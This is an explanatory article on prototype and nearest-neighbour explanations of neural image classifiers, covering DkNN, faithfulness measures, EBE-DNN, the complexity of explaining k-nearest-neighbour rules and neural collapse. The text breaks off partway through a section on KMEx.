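# Class prototypes and nearest-neighbour explanations of classifier decisions

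## Feature space, prototypes and neighbours

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for instance a photograph to one of 200 bird species. Most image classifiers today are neural networks. They compute each decision from millions of numbers set during training, and nobody can read the reason for a decision directly from those numbers. One family of explanations shows examples instead. For a photograph classified as a sparrow, a person sees the training photographs closest to it, or a prototype, which is a point that represents the class or some of its members. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, connect this practice with case-based reasoning, in which people solve a new problem by recalling a similar old one. What an example tells a person about the classifier is hard to say, and it depends on some geometry.

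### From an input to a class score

The first part of a classifying network, the backbone, turns the raw input, layer by layer, into a list of numbers called a feature vector. The backbone in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) turned a drawing of 28 by 28 pixels into 64 numbers. Those numbers are the drawing's coordinates in a 64-dimensional feature space, also called latent space or embedding space. Every layer of a network has its own feature space, but the one that matters most here is usually that of the last layer before the output.

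The output layer then scores the classes. Write z for the feature vector. For each class k the layer holds a weight vector w_k and a single number b_k, the bias, and computes

score_k = w_k · z + b_k

where the dot means: multiply matching entries and add up the products. The class with the highest score is the prediction. To get probabilities, the network applies a softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum.

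The decision boundary is the set of points where the two highest class scores are equal. The margin of an input is the difference between its two highest scores, so it is zero on the boundary. Nova and Estévez (2015), in *A Review of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, give two of the term's other meanings: how far an example can move before its class changes, and how far the classifier can shift before any classification changes.

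### Distances, and two rules that use them

Euclidean distance is the straight-line length between two points. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it compares their directions and ignores their lengths. The two distances can give different nearest neighbours. For example, (0,1) is closer to (1,0) than (10,0) is by Euclidean distance, at about 1.4 against 9, but (10,0) is closer by cosine distance, at exactly zero, because it points in the same direction as (1,0). The term "nearest neighbour" therefore means little without a stated distance and space.

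The space in which distance is measured matters at least as much. Poché and colleagues note in their survey that a distance between raw pixels depends only on the data, not on the network. To take the network into account, researchers measure distance in a feature space, often that of the last hidden layer, or weight the input features by their importance to the network. The survey finds no agreement on which option is best.

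Given a distance, the k-nearest-neighbour rule stores all the training examples, finds the k closest to the new input, and predicts the class that most of them belong to. With k = 1, the input takes the class of its nearest neighbour. The nearest-class-mean rule stores only the average feature vector of each class's training examples, called the class mean, and predicts the class whose mean is closest. *A Tutorial on Distance Metric Learning* (2018) describes this rule as efficient but weak on data that do not group around their means.

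Averaging a class into a prototype discards information about how much its members vary. Zubek and Kuncheva (2018), in *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology*, give an example from an old dispute in psychology over whether people remember categories as central tendencies or as collections of instances. Watermelons vary in size much more than basketballs do, so a sphere halfway between a typical basketball and a typical watermelon is more likely to be a watermelon. The two averages alone would not favour either class, but a set of individual examples retains the difference in spread.

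### Three things called a prototype

The literature uses "prototype" for at least three kinds of object, and they support different claims.

A prototype may be an average, as in the nearest-class-mean rule; a learned vector, which training adjusts until it classifies well; or a real training example chosen to represent others. Bien and Tibshirani (2009), in *Classification by Set Cover*, compared standard methods of each kind and preferred real examples where people have to interpret the result. An average or a learned vector need not correspond to any possible input. Zubek and Kuncheva point out that generated prototypes can even be physically impossible, which does not matter if the only aim is to tell classes apart, but it does matter for an explanation because a person has to look at the prototype.

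A real example isn't necessarily typical. Hart's condensing algorithm of 1968 goes through the training data and stores each example that the examples stored so far would misclassify, so it tends to collect odd cases near the class borders. Wilson's editing algorithm of 1972 deletes every example whose label differs from the majority label of its neighbours, and the remaining examples lie deep inside the classes. Both algorithms return real examples, but a person shown Hart's set to illustrate the digit 7 would get the wrong idea of what a 7 usually looks like.

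These methods predate the networks that now use them. Fix and Hodges (1951), in *Discriminatory Analysis*, a report for the US Air Force School of Aviation Medicine, wanted to decide which of two populations an observation came from without assuming that either followed a normal curve or any other set form. They proposed drawing a region around the observation that holds k sample points in total, and counting how many came from each population. As the samples grow, with k growing more slowly, the decisions come to agree with those of someone who knows both distributions exactly. Teuvo Kohonen introduced learned prototypes in the late 1980s with learning vector quantization. In a popular version that Nova and Estévez describe, when an input falls near the midplane between two prototypes of different classes, the prototype of its own class moves towards it and the other moves away. Bien and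 Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype Selection for Interpretable Classification*, went back to using real examples and treated choosing them as a set-cover problem. They put a ball of fixed radius around each candidate, then choose a few balls that cover as many examples of the class, and as few of the others, as possible. From 7,291 handwritten digits, their method picked many more 0s than 1s among its first 88 prototypes, since people write 0 in more ways. If every training example becomes a prototype, their classifier is the same as the nearest-neighbour rule.

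### Why the nearest-mean rule is a linear classifier

Classifying by distance sounds like a different activity from multiplying by weights. For class means and squared Euclidean distance it is the same activity, as Snell and colleagues show in a few lines. They were working on few-shot classification, in which a network must handle new classes from a handful of examples each, and their network scores class k by the negative squared distance from z to the class mean c_k. Expand that score:

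−‖z − c_k‖² = −z · z + 2c_k · z − c_k · c_k

The term −z · z, the squared length of z with a minus sign, is the same for every class. It raises or lowers all the scores together, so it cancels from every comparison between classes and from the softmax. What remains is

2c_k · z − c_k · c_k

which is an ordinary output layer with weights w_k = 2c_k and bias b_k = −c_k · c_k. The boundary between any two classes is a flat surface in feature space. It can still be a very crooked surface in the space of images, because the backbone bends the one space into the other. Snell and colleagues suspect that this is why so plain a rule works well: the backbone can learn all the bending required.

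They also found that squared Euclidean distance gave clearly better accuracy than cosine distance on small colour photographs. They conjecture that this is because averaging suits squared Euclidean distance. The mean of a set of points is the point with the least total squared Euclidean distance to them, and cosine distance is not in the family of measures for which that result holds.

For example, if the prototype of class A is at (0,0) and that of class B is at (4,0), the decision boundary is the line x = 2, where points are equally far from both. The equivalent output layer has weights (0,0) and bias 0 for A, and weights (8,0) and bias −16 for B. The point (1,0) has squared distances of 1 and 9 from the two prototypes, so its margin is 8 and the softmax gives A a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻⁸), about 0.9997.

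| Point | Squared distance to A | Squared distance to B | Margin | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,0) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.9997 |
| (1,100) | 10,001 | 10,009 | 8 | 0.9997 |
| (−4,0) | 16 | 64 | 48 | almost exactly 1 |

The probability depends only on the difference between an input's squared distances to A and B. The point (1,100) is far from both prototypes but has the same probability as (1,0). If the training examples all sit close to A and B, (1,100) is also an out-of-distribution input, one unlike those the classifier was trained on. The point (−4,0) is farther from A than (1,0) is but gets a higher probability of A. So "this input is close to A" describes the rule only loosely, even in a classifier that consists of nothing else. An accurate description would include how much closer the input is to A than to B.

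An ordinary output layer also learns its biases separately from its weights, whereas in the nearest-mean rule the weights determine the biases. Suppose training raises B's bias from −16 to −12. The boundary moves to x = 1.5, so the classifier now assigns the point (1.8, 0) to B, even though the point is closer to A (a distance of 1.8, against 2.2 to B). Someone who computed the two class means afterwards and presented the closer one as the reason for the decision would name the wrong class.

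If both prototypes move up by 50, to (0,50) and (4,50), any point's squared distances to the two prototypes change by the same amount, so every probability stays the same. Two classifiers can therefore have different prototypes and still agree on every input.

### Faithfulness, and explanations from outside and inside

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what determined the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They illustrate the difference with a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon perform better with the highlights than without them, because highlighted punctuation signals a wrong answer, but the highlights contain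 no information about how the classifier reached its output. Therefore, neither people's approval of an explanation nor their improved performance with it can measure its faithfulness.

Jacovi and Goldberg also collect the assumptions that researchers rely on when they test for faithfulness. One is that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently must be unfaithful. The prototypes at height 0 and height 50 fail by that standard. This seems to count against the assumption more than against the prototypes, because the two programs compute different distances. But it also means that nobody can tell which prototypes a classifier uses from its predictions alone. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse the assumptions, and they expect every method to fail strict tests eventually. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a given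 model, task or region of inputs.

A post hoc explanation is computed after a network has been trained, and its parts need not play any role in the network's decision. A built-in explanation consists of quantities that the network uses to decide. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that post hoc explanations are unsuitable for high-stakes decisions. Rudin mainly criticises explanations that use a second, simpler model to imitate the original. She reasons that a perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, so if people keep both, the imitation must be wrong somewhere. An imitation can also match the original's outputs for different reasons. For example, a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history may never use race, but because race correlates with both in the data, an imitation based on race could match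 its predictions fairly well. A defendant would then be told, wrongly, that race decided the case.

Rudin recommends using models that supply their own explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg answer that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs the same tests as any other. They cite attention weights, numbers inside language networks that many researchers had read as built-in explanations until later experiments cast doubt on them.

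Explanations by example do not fit neatly into this dispute. Looking up neighbours in a trained network is post hoc, but it does not involve building a second model to imitate the network. The distances are measured in the network's own feature space, though they may have played no part in the score. A nearest-class-mean classifier uses these distances as its scores. ProtoPNet, which compares patches of an image with part-prototypes (prototypes that each stand for a patch), also builds the comparison into its score. Even in these models, the built-in explanation starts at the feature vector. Why the backbone put the input at (1,0) rather than (3,0) remains as obscure as in any other network.

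Any system that offers "this input is close to that one" as an explanation therefore has to make two things clear. The first is what "close" means, because the network's distance compares feature vectors while the person compares pictures. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round, where the viewer may think the comparison is about colour when the model relies on shape. The second is whether closeness produced the decision or was measured afterwards.

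## Deep k-nearest neighbours, which looks up similar training examples

The idea of explaining a neural network's prediction with training cases that the network represents similarly dates from the 1990s. In *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999) used the trained model to measure the distance between cases. For a neural network, they compared the activations of the hidden units, which are the numbers the network computes between input and output. The training case with the most similar activations serves as the explanation. They intended the method for medicine, where people need to understand the predictions of complicated models.

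Those early networks had a single hidden layer, so there was only one feature space to search. A modern network has many layers, and an input's nearest neighbours can change from one layer to the next. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) introduces an algorithm, DkNN, that searches every layer for neighbours and chooses the class from their labels instead of from the network's output layer.

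### How the algorithm works

Papernot and McDaniel start with a network trained in the ordinary way. They run every training example through it once and store the feature vector from each layer, along with the example's label. For a new input, they compute the feature vector at each layer and find the k training examples whose vectors at that layer are closest by cosine distance. Feature vectors in the early layers can have tens of thousands of entries, so an exact search would be slow. They instead use locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts vectors into buckets so that similar vectors tend to share one, and search only the vectors that share a bucket with the input's.

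The next step is to count disagreements. For an input x and a candidate class j, the nonconformity is the number of neighbours, added up over all the layers, whose label is not j:

α(x, j) = Σ over layers of (neighbours at that layer with a label other than j)

A low count means that the training data support class j. But it is hard to know what counts as low, because even an ordinary input with an obvious class may have a few neighbours from other classes, and more of them on a difficult task. Papernot and McDaniel therefore set aside some labelled examples that the network never trained on, the calibration set, and compute the nonconformity of each one with its true label. Each candidate class for the new input then gets a score between 0 and 1:

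p_j(x) = the fraction of calibration examples whose nonconformity is at least α(x, j)

The method predicts the class with the highest p_j. That p_j is the prediction's credibility, and 1 minus the second-highest p_j is its confidence. The comparison with held-out examples comes from conformal prediction, a statistical framework for measuring the reliability of an existing classifier's output.

Suppose a network has three layers and k is 5, so every input has 15 neighbours. For one photograph, 13 of the neighbours have the label "panda" and 2 have the label "bus", so the nonconformity is 2 for panda and 13 for bus. Of 100 calibration examples, 40 have a nonconformity of at least 2 and one has at least 13, so p is 0.40 for panda and 0.01 for bus. The algorithm predicts panda with a credibility of 0.40 and a confidence of 0.99.

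The credibility is only 0.40, even though 87% of the neighbours agree, because 60 of the 100 calibration examples have at most one disagreeing neighbour. This photograph has two, which puts it among the 40% of ordinary inputs with the weakest support. Credibility therefore measures how an input's support ranks against that of ordinary inputs, not the probability that the prediction is correct.

Confidence is not very informative without credibility. Suppose a second photograph has five panda neighbours, five bus neighbours and five dog neighbours. The nonconformity is 10 for each of the three classes. If 3 of the 100 calibration examples have a nonconformity of at least 10, then p is 0.03 for all three classes, so the credibility is 0.03 and the confidence is 0.97. The confidence is high because no rival class has much support, but the low credibility shows that the predicted class doesn't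 have much support either.

The sum over layers also doesn't show which layers the disagreeing neighbours come from. In the first example, the nonconformity is 2 whether the two bus neighbours both come from the first layer, where similarity depends mostly on colour and texture, or both from the last layer, just before the decision.

### What the 2018 experiments found

Papernot and McDaniel tested the algorithm on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), house numbers from Google Street View (SVHN) and 43 kinds of traffic sign (GTSRB), with 75 neighbours per layer. Replacing the output layer barely changed accuracy. The plain networks scored 99.2%, 90.6% and 93.4% on the three tasks, and DkNN scored 99.1%, 90.9% and 93.6%.

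They then gave the classifiers out-of-distribution inputs. Their summary of the results is that credibility stayed below 10%, against 20–50% for the plain network's softmax probabilities, but their own averages fit the first figure only on MNIST:

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Mean credibility | Mean softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Letters A to J | 6% | 33% |
| MNIST digits | Digits rotated by 45° | 9% | 31% |
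| SVHN house numbers | Photographs of animals and objects | 15% | 52% |
| SVHN house numbers | House numbers rotated by 45° | 18% | 33% |

The last two columns are on different scales. The softmax probability was almost always above 80% on ordinary test images, so it also fell a long way on unfamiliar ones. Credibility on ordinary house numbers ranged from 0 to 1, so some of them must score no higher than the average photograph of an animal. Low credibility is a useful warning that the training data offer little support, but it doesn't distinguish unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones.

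Papernot and McDaniel also looked for test images where DkNN gave high credibility to a class other than the official label. They found mislabelled digits, such as a 4 labelled as a 9, and digits that a person could read in two ways.

Papernot and McDaniel's main demonstration of neighbours as explanations concerns racial bias. Stock and Cissé had found that a ResNet image classifier trained on ImageNet labelled a picture of Barack Obama throwing an American football in a stadium "basketball". Papernot and McDaniel looked up the picture's ten nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer, searching only among training images of the predicted class. Seven showed black basketball players and three white ones. The ball in these images was similar in colour to the football and was often in the air near the top of the picture. When they cropped the football out of the photograph, the prediction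 changed to "racket", and the neighbours were now all white tennis players on green lawns, dressed in white and with a hand in the air. They concluded that the ball had contributed to the first prediction in addition to skin colour.

Most of the evidence for that conclusion comes from cropping the input, which changed the output. The neighbours suggested what to crop, but a viewer could not have told from them alone whether the prediction depended on skin colour, the ball, the white clothing or the position of the arms. The search was also limited to the predicted class, so it could not have returned an image that counted against the prediction. The ordinary ResNet's output layer made the prediction without using the neighbours, so they were a post hoc explanation rather than a built-in one, as they are in the full DkNN algorithm.

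Papernot and McDaniel also hoped to defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered to fool the classifier in ways a person barely notices. The alteration is small in the pixels but grows through the layers, so the neighbours in early layers often still belong to the correct class. On the traffic signs, three standard attacks cut the plain network's accuracy to 12.3%, 6.5% and 3.0%. DkNN scored 22.3%, 13.6% and 74.5% on the same altered images. Under the first two attacks, DkNN was still wrong most of the time, but it usually gave its wrong answers low credibility, whereas the plain network was often over 90% confident in its mistakes.

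An attacker who knows about the neighbour search can target it directly. Papernot and McDaniel tested this by altering each image so that its first-layer feature vector moved towards that of an image from another class. This fooled DkNN on 19.6% of the handwritten digits and 70.0% of the house numbers. They argued that the successful attacks had changed the images so much that a person would also find them ambiguous or read the wrong digit. Later attacks designed specifically for classifiers that use neighbours worked considerably better, so high credibility does not rule out an attack.

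### Removing the neighbours and training again

The full DkNN algorithm computes its output from the neighbours. In the Obama example, as in Caruana's proposal, the network produces the output itself, and the neighbours are only shown beside it. Researchers can test whether these neighbours account for the prediction.

Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, first measured how often an input's single nearest neighbour has the label that the network predicts for the input. They used cosine distance to find neighbours for 1,000 test images from MNIST and 1,000 from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. On MNIST, the labels matched for 96.2% of images in the first layer and 99.8% in the last. On CIFAR-10, they matched for 32.8% in the first layer and 88.1% in the last. They therefore chose the last layer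 as the best place to look for neighbours.

Even there, about one CIFAR-10 photograph in eight has a nearest neighbour whose label differs from the prediction. The first-layer figure is also a reason to doubt DkNN's equal weighting of layers. Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on digits and traffic signs. Neighbours in the early layers are a good guide to the class for handwritten digits, at least, but mostly not for photographs of animals.

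Yadav and Chaudhuri tested whether the neighbours played a part in the decision, since high agreement doesn't show that they did. They took 500 test images from each dataset, removed each image's 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 nearest neighbours from the training data, and trained a new network from scratch. They then recorded whether the new network predicted a different class for the test image and how much the loss changed. The loss is the measure of error that training tries to reduce, so it should go up if the neighbours had been helping.

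On MNIST, the prediction changed for at most 1% of the images, and the average loss rose slightly. On CIFAR-10, the prediction changed for 21.2% of the images when one neighbour was missing and for 19.5% when 20 were missing, with no clear trend in between. The average CIFAR-10 loss fell, by about 0.41 when one neighbour was missing, and the loss rose for only 30% of the images.

Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that the remaining training data contain enough information to make up for a few missing examples. This is plausible, since CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of each class, but it doesn't explain why a fifth of the predictions changed after one image was removed. Two networks trained on the same data usually disagree on some inputs, because training starts from random numbers. Yadav and Chaudhuri report no comparison in which randomly chosen examples were removed, so we can't tell how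 many of the changes were related to the neighbours. Since removing 20 neighbours changed no more predictions than removing one, most of the changes probably had other causes.

Yadav and Chaudhuri also repeated the test with influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a given input would change if a training example were left out of training. Examples chosen this way should matter more than neighbours, which are chosen only for their resemblance to the input. Removing the most influential examples changed 19–23% of the CIFAR-10 predictions, about the same as removing neighbours. However, to save computing time, the search covered only 1,000 training images, so it may have missed the ones that mattered most.

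Even a perfect removal test would show only whether the network would have learned something different without these examples. A person who sees a neighbour may instead take it to mean that, in making the present decision, the network processes the two images in much the same way. That can be true even if removing the neighbour changes nothing, because the network learned the same thing from thousands of similar images.

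### Consistency and sufficiency

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) proposes measures of how well an explanation for one input predicts what the classifier does with other inputs. These measures need no retraining.

Consistency means that inputs with the same explanation should get the same prediction. Suppose f(x) is the predicted class of an input x and e(x) is its explanation. The consistency at x is the probability that f(x′) = f(x) for an input x′ drawn at random from all those with e(x′) = e(x). The consistency of the system is the average of this probability over all inputs.

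Suppose the explanation is always the single nearest training image, and one picture of a cat is the nearest neighbour of ten equally common inputs. The classifier predicts "cat" for nine of them and "dog" for one. Consistency is 0.9 for each of the nine "cat" inputs and 0.1 for the "dog" input, for an average of 0.82. This is also the accuracy of a person who sees only the explanation and guesses at random, saying "cat" 90% of the time and "dog" 10% of the time. Someone who always guessed "cat" would be right 90% of the time.

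Sufficiency measures how often the classifier makes the same prediction for all the inputs an explanation applies to, including inputs for which the system would show a different explanation. If the picture of the cat justifies one prediction of "cat", the classifier should also predict "cat" for every other input the picture applies to. Measuring this requires a rule for when a neighbour applies to an input, and Dasgupta and colleagues consider two. Under one rule, a training image applies to the inputs that have it as their nearest neighbour, which makes sufficiency the same as consistency. Under the other, it applies to every input within a fixed distance. If 20 equally common inputs lie within that distance of the cat picture and the classifier predicts "cat" for 15 of them, the picture's sufficiency as a reason for "cat" is 0.75.

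The fixed distance is easier for a person to check than the nearest-neighbour rule, which requires access to all the candidate images. But when the distance is between feature vectors, even this check needs the network, because a person can't tell by looking whether two photographs are within 0.3 of each other in the last hidden layer.

A system can also achieve perfect consistency trivially. If the search covers only training images of the predicted class, as it did for the photograph of Obama, any two inputs with the same neighbour must have the same prediction. Consistency is therefore 1 whatever the distance measure, and would be even if the system picked a random image of that class. Sufficiency with a fixed distance is a harder test, because an input close to the same basketball player might get a different prediction.

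Estimating either measure requires explanations that recur. Dasgupta and colleagues show that the number of inputs needed for a good estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of different explanations, and that no estimate is possible if every input gets its own. In one of their experiments, the explanation of a film review's classification was every word in the review. These explanations had a true consistency of 1, since identical reviews get the same prediction, but the estimate was 0 because no explanation appeared twice. A display of ten neighbours from 50,000 training images has the same problem, as hardly any two inputs will share all ten. A small fixed set of prototypes is much easier to check.

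The values also depend on the inputs that people give the classifier. When Dasgupta and colleagues split a census dataset into two populations with different proportions of high earners, the explanation method with the highest consistency in one population did not have the highest in the other.

### Replacing the output layer with a vote

Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, propose EBE-DNN, a method in which the neighbours make the decision, so there is no doubt that they had a part in it. They train a network, freeze it, and choose a layer. The k-nearest-neighbour rule then classifies each new input by cosine distance at that layer, and the k examples that vote are the explanation. EBE-DNN is simpler than DkNN because it uses one layer instead of all of them and needs no calibration set.

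The effect of removing a training example from the neighbour search is easy to work out, provided that the frozen network stays the same. If seven of the ten neighbours are cats and three are dogs, deleting one of the cats brings in the eleventh-nearest example, and the new vote is at worst six to four for cats. This calculation requires no retraining and involves no random variation, but it leaves out whatever the deleted image contributed to the network during training.

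Dong and colleagues tested the method with ResNet18, which has 20 convolutional layers by their count, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The neighbours' vote was more accurate than the original network at all but one layer on MNIST and at a range of layers on Fashion-MNIST. The middle layers did best on both. On CIFAR-10 the vote matched the original network at layers 16 and 19 but did much worse at layer 15. The number of neighbours made less difference than the layer. For CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues suggest ten neighbours as a compromise between accuracy and a set small enough to look through.

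These comparisons slightly favour the vote, because choosing the best of 20 layers by their test results tends to select one that did well partly by luck. Still, the results support the claim that a handful of examples can decide the class with little or no loss of accuracy on these fairly easy tasks.

The choice of layer also changes the explanation. For a blue car on a white background, the neighbours in the earliest layers were mostly images with the same colours and smooth surfaces. In the middle layers they were cars with a similar bonnet and headlights, and in the deepest layers some looked quite unlike the original but were still vehicles with wheels. At layer 15, where accuracy dropped, the neighbours came from several other classes. A person who saw only the middle-layer neighbours might conclude that the shape of the bonnet matters, but would get a less specific impression from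 those at layer 19, where accuracy was similar.

Dong and colleagues read such sets as evidence of what the network relies on. They infer that fur pattern and ear shape matter to the classification of a cat because most of its ten neighbours have white fur around the mouth and all have triangular ears. They did not test this by altering the fur or the ears. Ten cats will all have triangular ears whatever the reason for their selection, so this inference is weaker than the one from the cropped football.

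The examples are a built-in explanation of the vote, but the vote is a new classifier and may make different predictions from the original network even if it is equally accurate. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on as many as 20% of inputs if they make their mistakes on different ones. EBE-DNN therefore explains decisions faithfully for someone who uses it in place of the network, but for someone who keeps the original output layer, it gives a post hoc explanation like any other neighbour search.

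### Why the neighbours themselves need explaining

Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* that seeing the neighbours isn't enough to explain a k-nearest-neighbour classifier's decision when each example has hundreds or thousands of features. People often regard these classifiers as self-explanatory because they can look at the examples responsible for a decision. The researchers trained a classifier on black-and-white images of the digits 4 and 9, using a single nearest neighbour and measuring distance on the raw pixels. It correctly classified a test image as a 4 because the nearest training image was a 4, but seeing that neighbour doesn't reveal which of the 784 pixels made the test image closer to a 4 than to a 9. When they searched for the smallest change that would turn the answer into a 9, they found one that altered 13 pixels, in places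 where the shapes of the two digits differ.

The altered image is a counterfactual explanation, an input as close as possible to the original that the classifier assigns to a different class. Barceló and colleagues also study abductive explanations, or sufficient reasons, which are sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever the values of the other features. In one of their examples, an input has three features, each 0 or 1, and the class is positive only if the third feature is 1 and at least one of the first two is also 1. For the input (0, 0, 0), the third feature alone is a sufficient reason for the negative class, and so are the first two features together. Removing a feature from either set would lose the guarantee, but the set with one feature is the smallest.

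The difficulty of computing these explanations depends on the distance measure. In the table, "polynomial" means that, for any fixed k, computing time grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem. The other entries mark problems that have no polynomial-time method unless widely held assumptions in computer science are wrong. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably even harder than NP-complete ones.

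| Task | Euclidean distance | Sum of absolute differences | Number of differing 0/1 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find whether a counterfactual lies within a given distance | Polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Check a sufficient reason, k = 1 | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Check a sufficient reason, k = 3 or more | Polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Find whether a sufficient reason of a given size exists, k = 1 | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
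| The same, k = 3 or more | NP-complete | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Euclidean distance is easier because the points equally far from two training examples form a flat surface, as they do for two class means. Flat surfaces therefore bound the region where a given set of neighbours wins the vote. To find the closest counterfactual, a program can go through these regions one by one and find the nearest point in each, which is a standard optimisation problem. But the number of regions grows very quickly with k, and Barceló and colleagues show that a method without this kind of growth is unlikely to exist. With the sum of absolute differences, the points equally far from two examples do not form a flat surface, so the method fails.

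Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard under every distance they consider. Their proof for 0/1 features and k = 1 starts from a known hard problem on networks of points and lines, which is to choose as few points as possible so that every line has at least one chosen end. Each point becomes a feature. Each line becomes a negative example with a 1 at its two ends and 0 elsewhere, and two positive examples that each keep only one of those 1s. The input to explain is all zeros, so it is closer to the positive examples. If a set of features fixed at 0 includes at least one end of every line, then however the other features change, each negative example is farther from the input than one of its positive examples, and the class stays the same. If the set misses both ends of some line, the input can change into that line's negative example, which changes the class. The smallest sufficient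 reason is therefore the smallest choice of points, so a fast method for finding it would also solve the known hard problem quickly.

These results concern the worst case, and practical problems are often easier. For k = 1, Barceló and colleagues computed explanations on a laptop in under two minutes for datasets with hundreds of features, even for some of the hard problems.

Their analysis best suits classifiers that compare inputs directly, where each feature is a pixel or a recorded measurement. In EBE-DNN, the features are the activations of a hidden layer. A sufficient reason would then be a list of activations, say entries 12, 87 and 301 of the feature vector, which a person could not interpret. A counterfactual in the feature space may not correspond to any image. An explanation in terms of pixels would have to go back through the backbone. In pixel space the regions no longer have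 flat sides, so the fast method for Euclidean distance doesn't work.

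## Class prototypes computed from a network already trained

A neighbour search returns individual training images, any of which may be unusual. A class prototype summarises many images at once, so a person can compare the input with one or a few points per class. This only works if the feature vectors of a class lie close enough together for one point to represent them. They often do in the last layer before the output. The output layer can separate classes only with flat boundaries, so the loss falls when the backbone puts each class in a compact group away from the others.

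### How features gather at their class means

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), Papyan, Han and Donoho studied what happens when training continues after a network classifies almost every training image correctly. The loss can still fall at that stage because the scores of the correct classes can keep rising. They trained networks of three common designs (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, and tracked the feature vectors in the last layer.

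They observed four changes, which they call neural collapse:

- The features of each class's training images gather at the class mean.
- The class means spread out evenly. Measured from the average of all the means, they approach equal lengths, and every pair forms the same angle, the widest that so many vectors can all form with one another.
- The output layer's weight vector for each class comes to point in the same direction as that class's mean.
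- The network's decisions come to agree with the nearest-class-mean rule.

With C classes, the angle between any two class means, measured from the centre, has a cosine of −1/(C − 1). Two class means end up on opposite sides of the centre, three form an equilateral triangle, and with ten, each pair is about 96° apart.

The fourth change follows from the first two. Write m for the average of the class means and d_k = c_k − m for the position of class k's mean relative to it. For fully collapsed features and a squared-error loss, Papyan and colleagues prove that the best output layer gives class k the score

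α d_k · (z − m) + a constant

where z is the input's feature vector, and α and the constant are the same for every class. The nearest-mean rule is also a linear classifier, with biases that depend only on the lengths of the class means. Measured from m, those lengths are all equal here, so the biases cancel and the class with the highest score is the one with the closest mean. Papyan and colleagues prove a similar result for cross-entropy, the loss that they used in their experiments. In a network like this, the shifted bias that made the closer mean the wrong answer in the earlier two-class example can't occur.

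The argument also applies to a feature vector z that is far from every class mean, so the agreement should extend to new images. Papyan and colleagues found that the share of test images on which the network disagreed with the nearest-mean rule fell towards zero as training went on.

However, the training conditions were favourable. Every class had the same number of training images, which for ImageNet meant using only 600 per class. The researchers did not use data augmentation, the usual practice of adding randomly cropped or flipped copies of the images. They trained by stochastic gradient descent for 300 or 350 passes through the data, well past the point where training errors had almost disappeared.

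Even then, some of the networks were far from full collapse. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) compares the 2020 measurements across datasets. On handwritten digits, the variation within classes was about a ten-thousandth of the variation between them, but on ImageNet it was larger than the variation between them. Networks trained for an ordinary length of time may not collapse at all. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked networks on two image tasks and two text tasks and found no strong evidence of collapse within the standard number of training steps.

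Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, asked whether the features of test images collapse too. They trained networks on five image datasets until the training loss was close to zero. The spread of the training features became negligible in many but not all cases, while the spread of the test features never did. When they trained a network on more CIFAR-10 images, the test features became more compact, but the training features, measured at the end of training, became less compact.

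Hui and colleagues also explain why perfect collapse on test data is unrealistic. Their definition requires it to happen whatever the size of the training set, so even a network trained on ten images would have to put every new image at the mean of that image's most probable class. No classifier could be more accurate than that. If the definition did not require the class to be correct, collapse would not imply accuracy. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) points out that a network could put every test image exactly at a class mean and still choose the wrong mean each time.

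The two findings about test images are compatible. The network and the nearest-mean rule choose the same class when an image is on the same side of both decision boundaries, even if it doesn't lie at a class mean. So for a network trained as Papyan and colleagues describe, "this input is closest to the sparrow mean" can be an accurate account of the last step of the decision. For other networks, someone has to measure how often the two rules agree.

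Complete collapse would also make prototypes and neighbours much less informative. If every class mean were equally far from every other, the sparrow mean would be as far from the finch mean as from the truck mean, so the distances would not show which classes look alike. If all the sparrows had the same feature vector, every training sparrow would be an equally good nearest neighbour. A person can learn something from a display of similar sparrows only because collapse has not yet removed all the variation among their feature vectors.

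### KMEx, which gives each class several prototypes

A class mean can lie where the class has no members. Suppose half of class A's feature vectors lie around (−4,0) and the other half around (4,0), while class B lies around (2,3). The mean of A is (0,0). The nearest-mean rule assigns the point (4,1) to B because it is 2.8 from B's mean and 4.1 from A's, even though one of A's groups is only 1 away.

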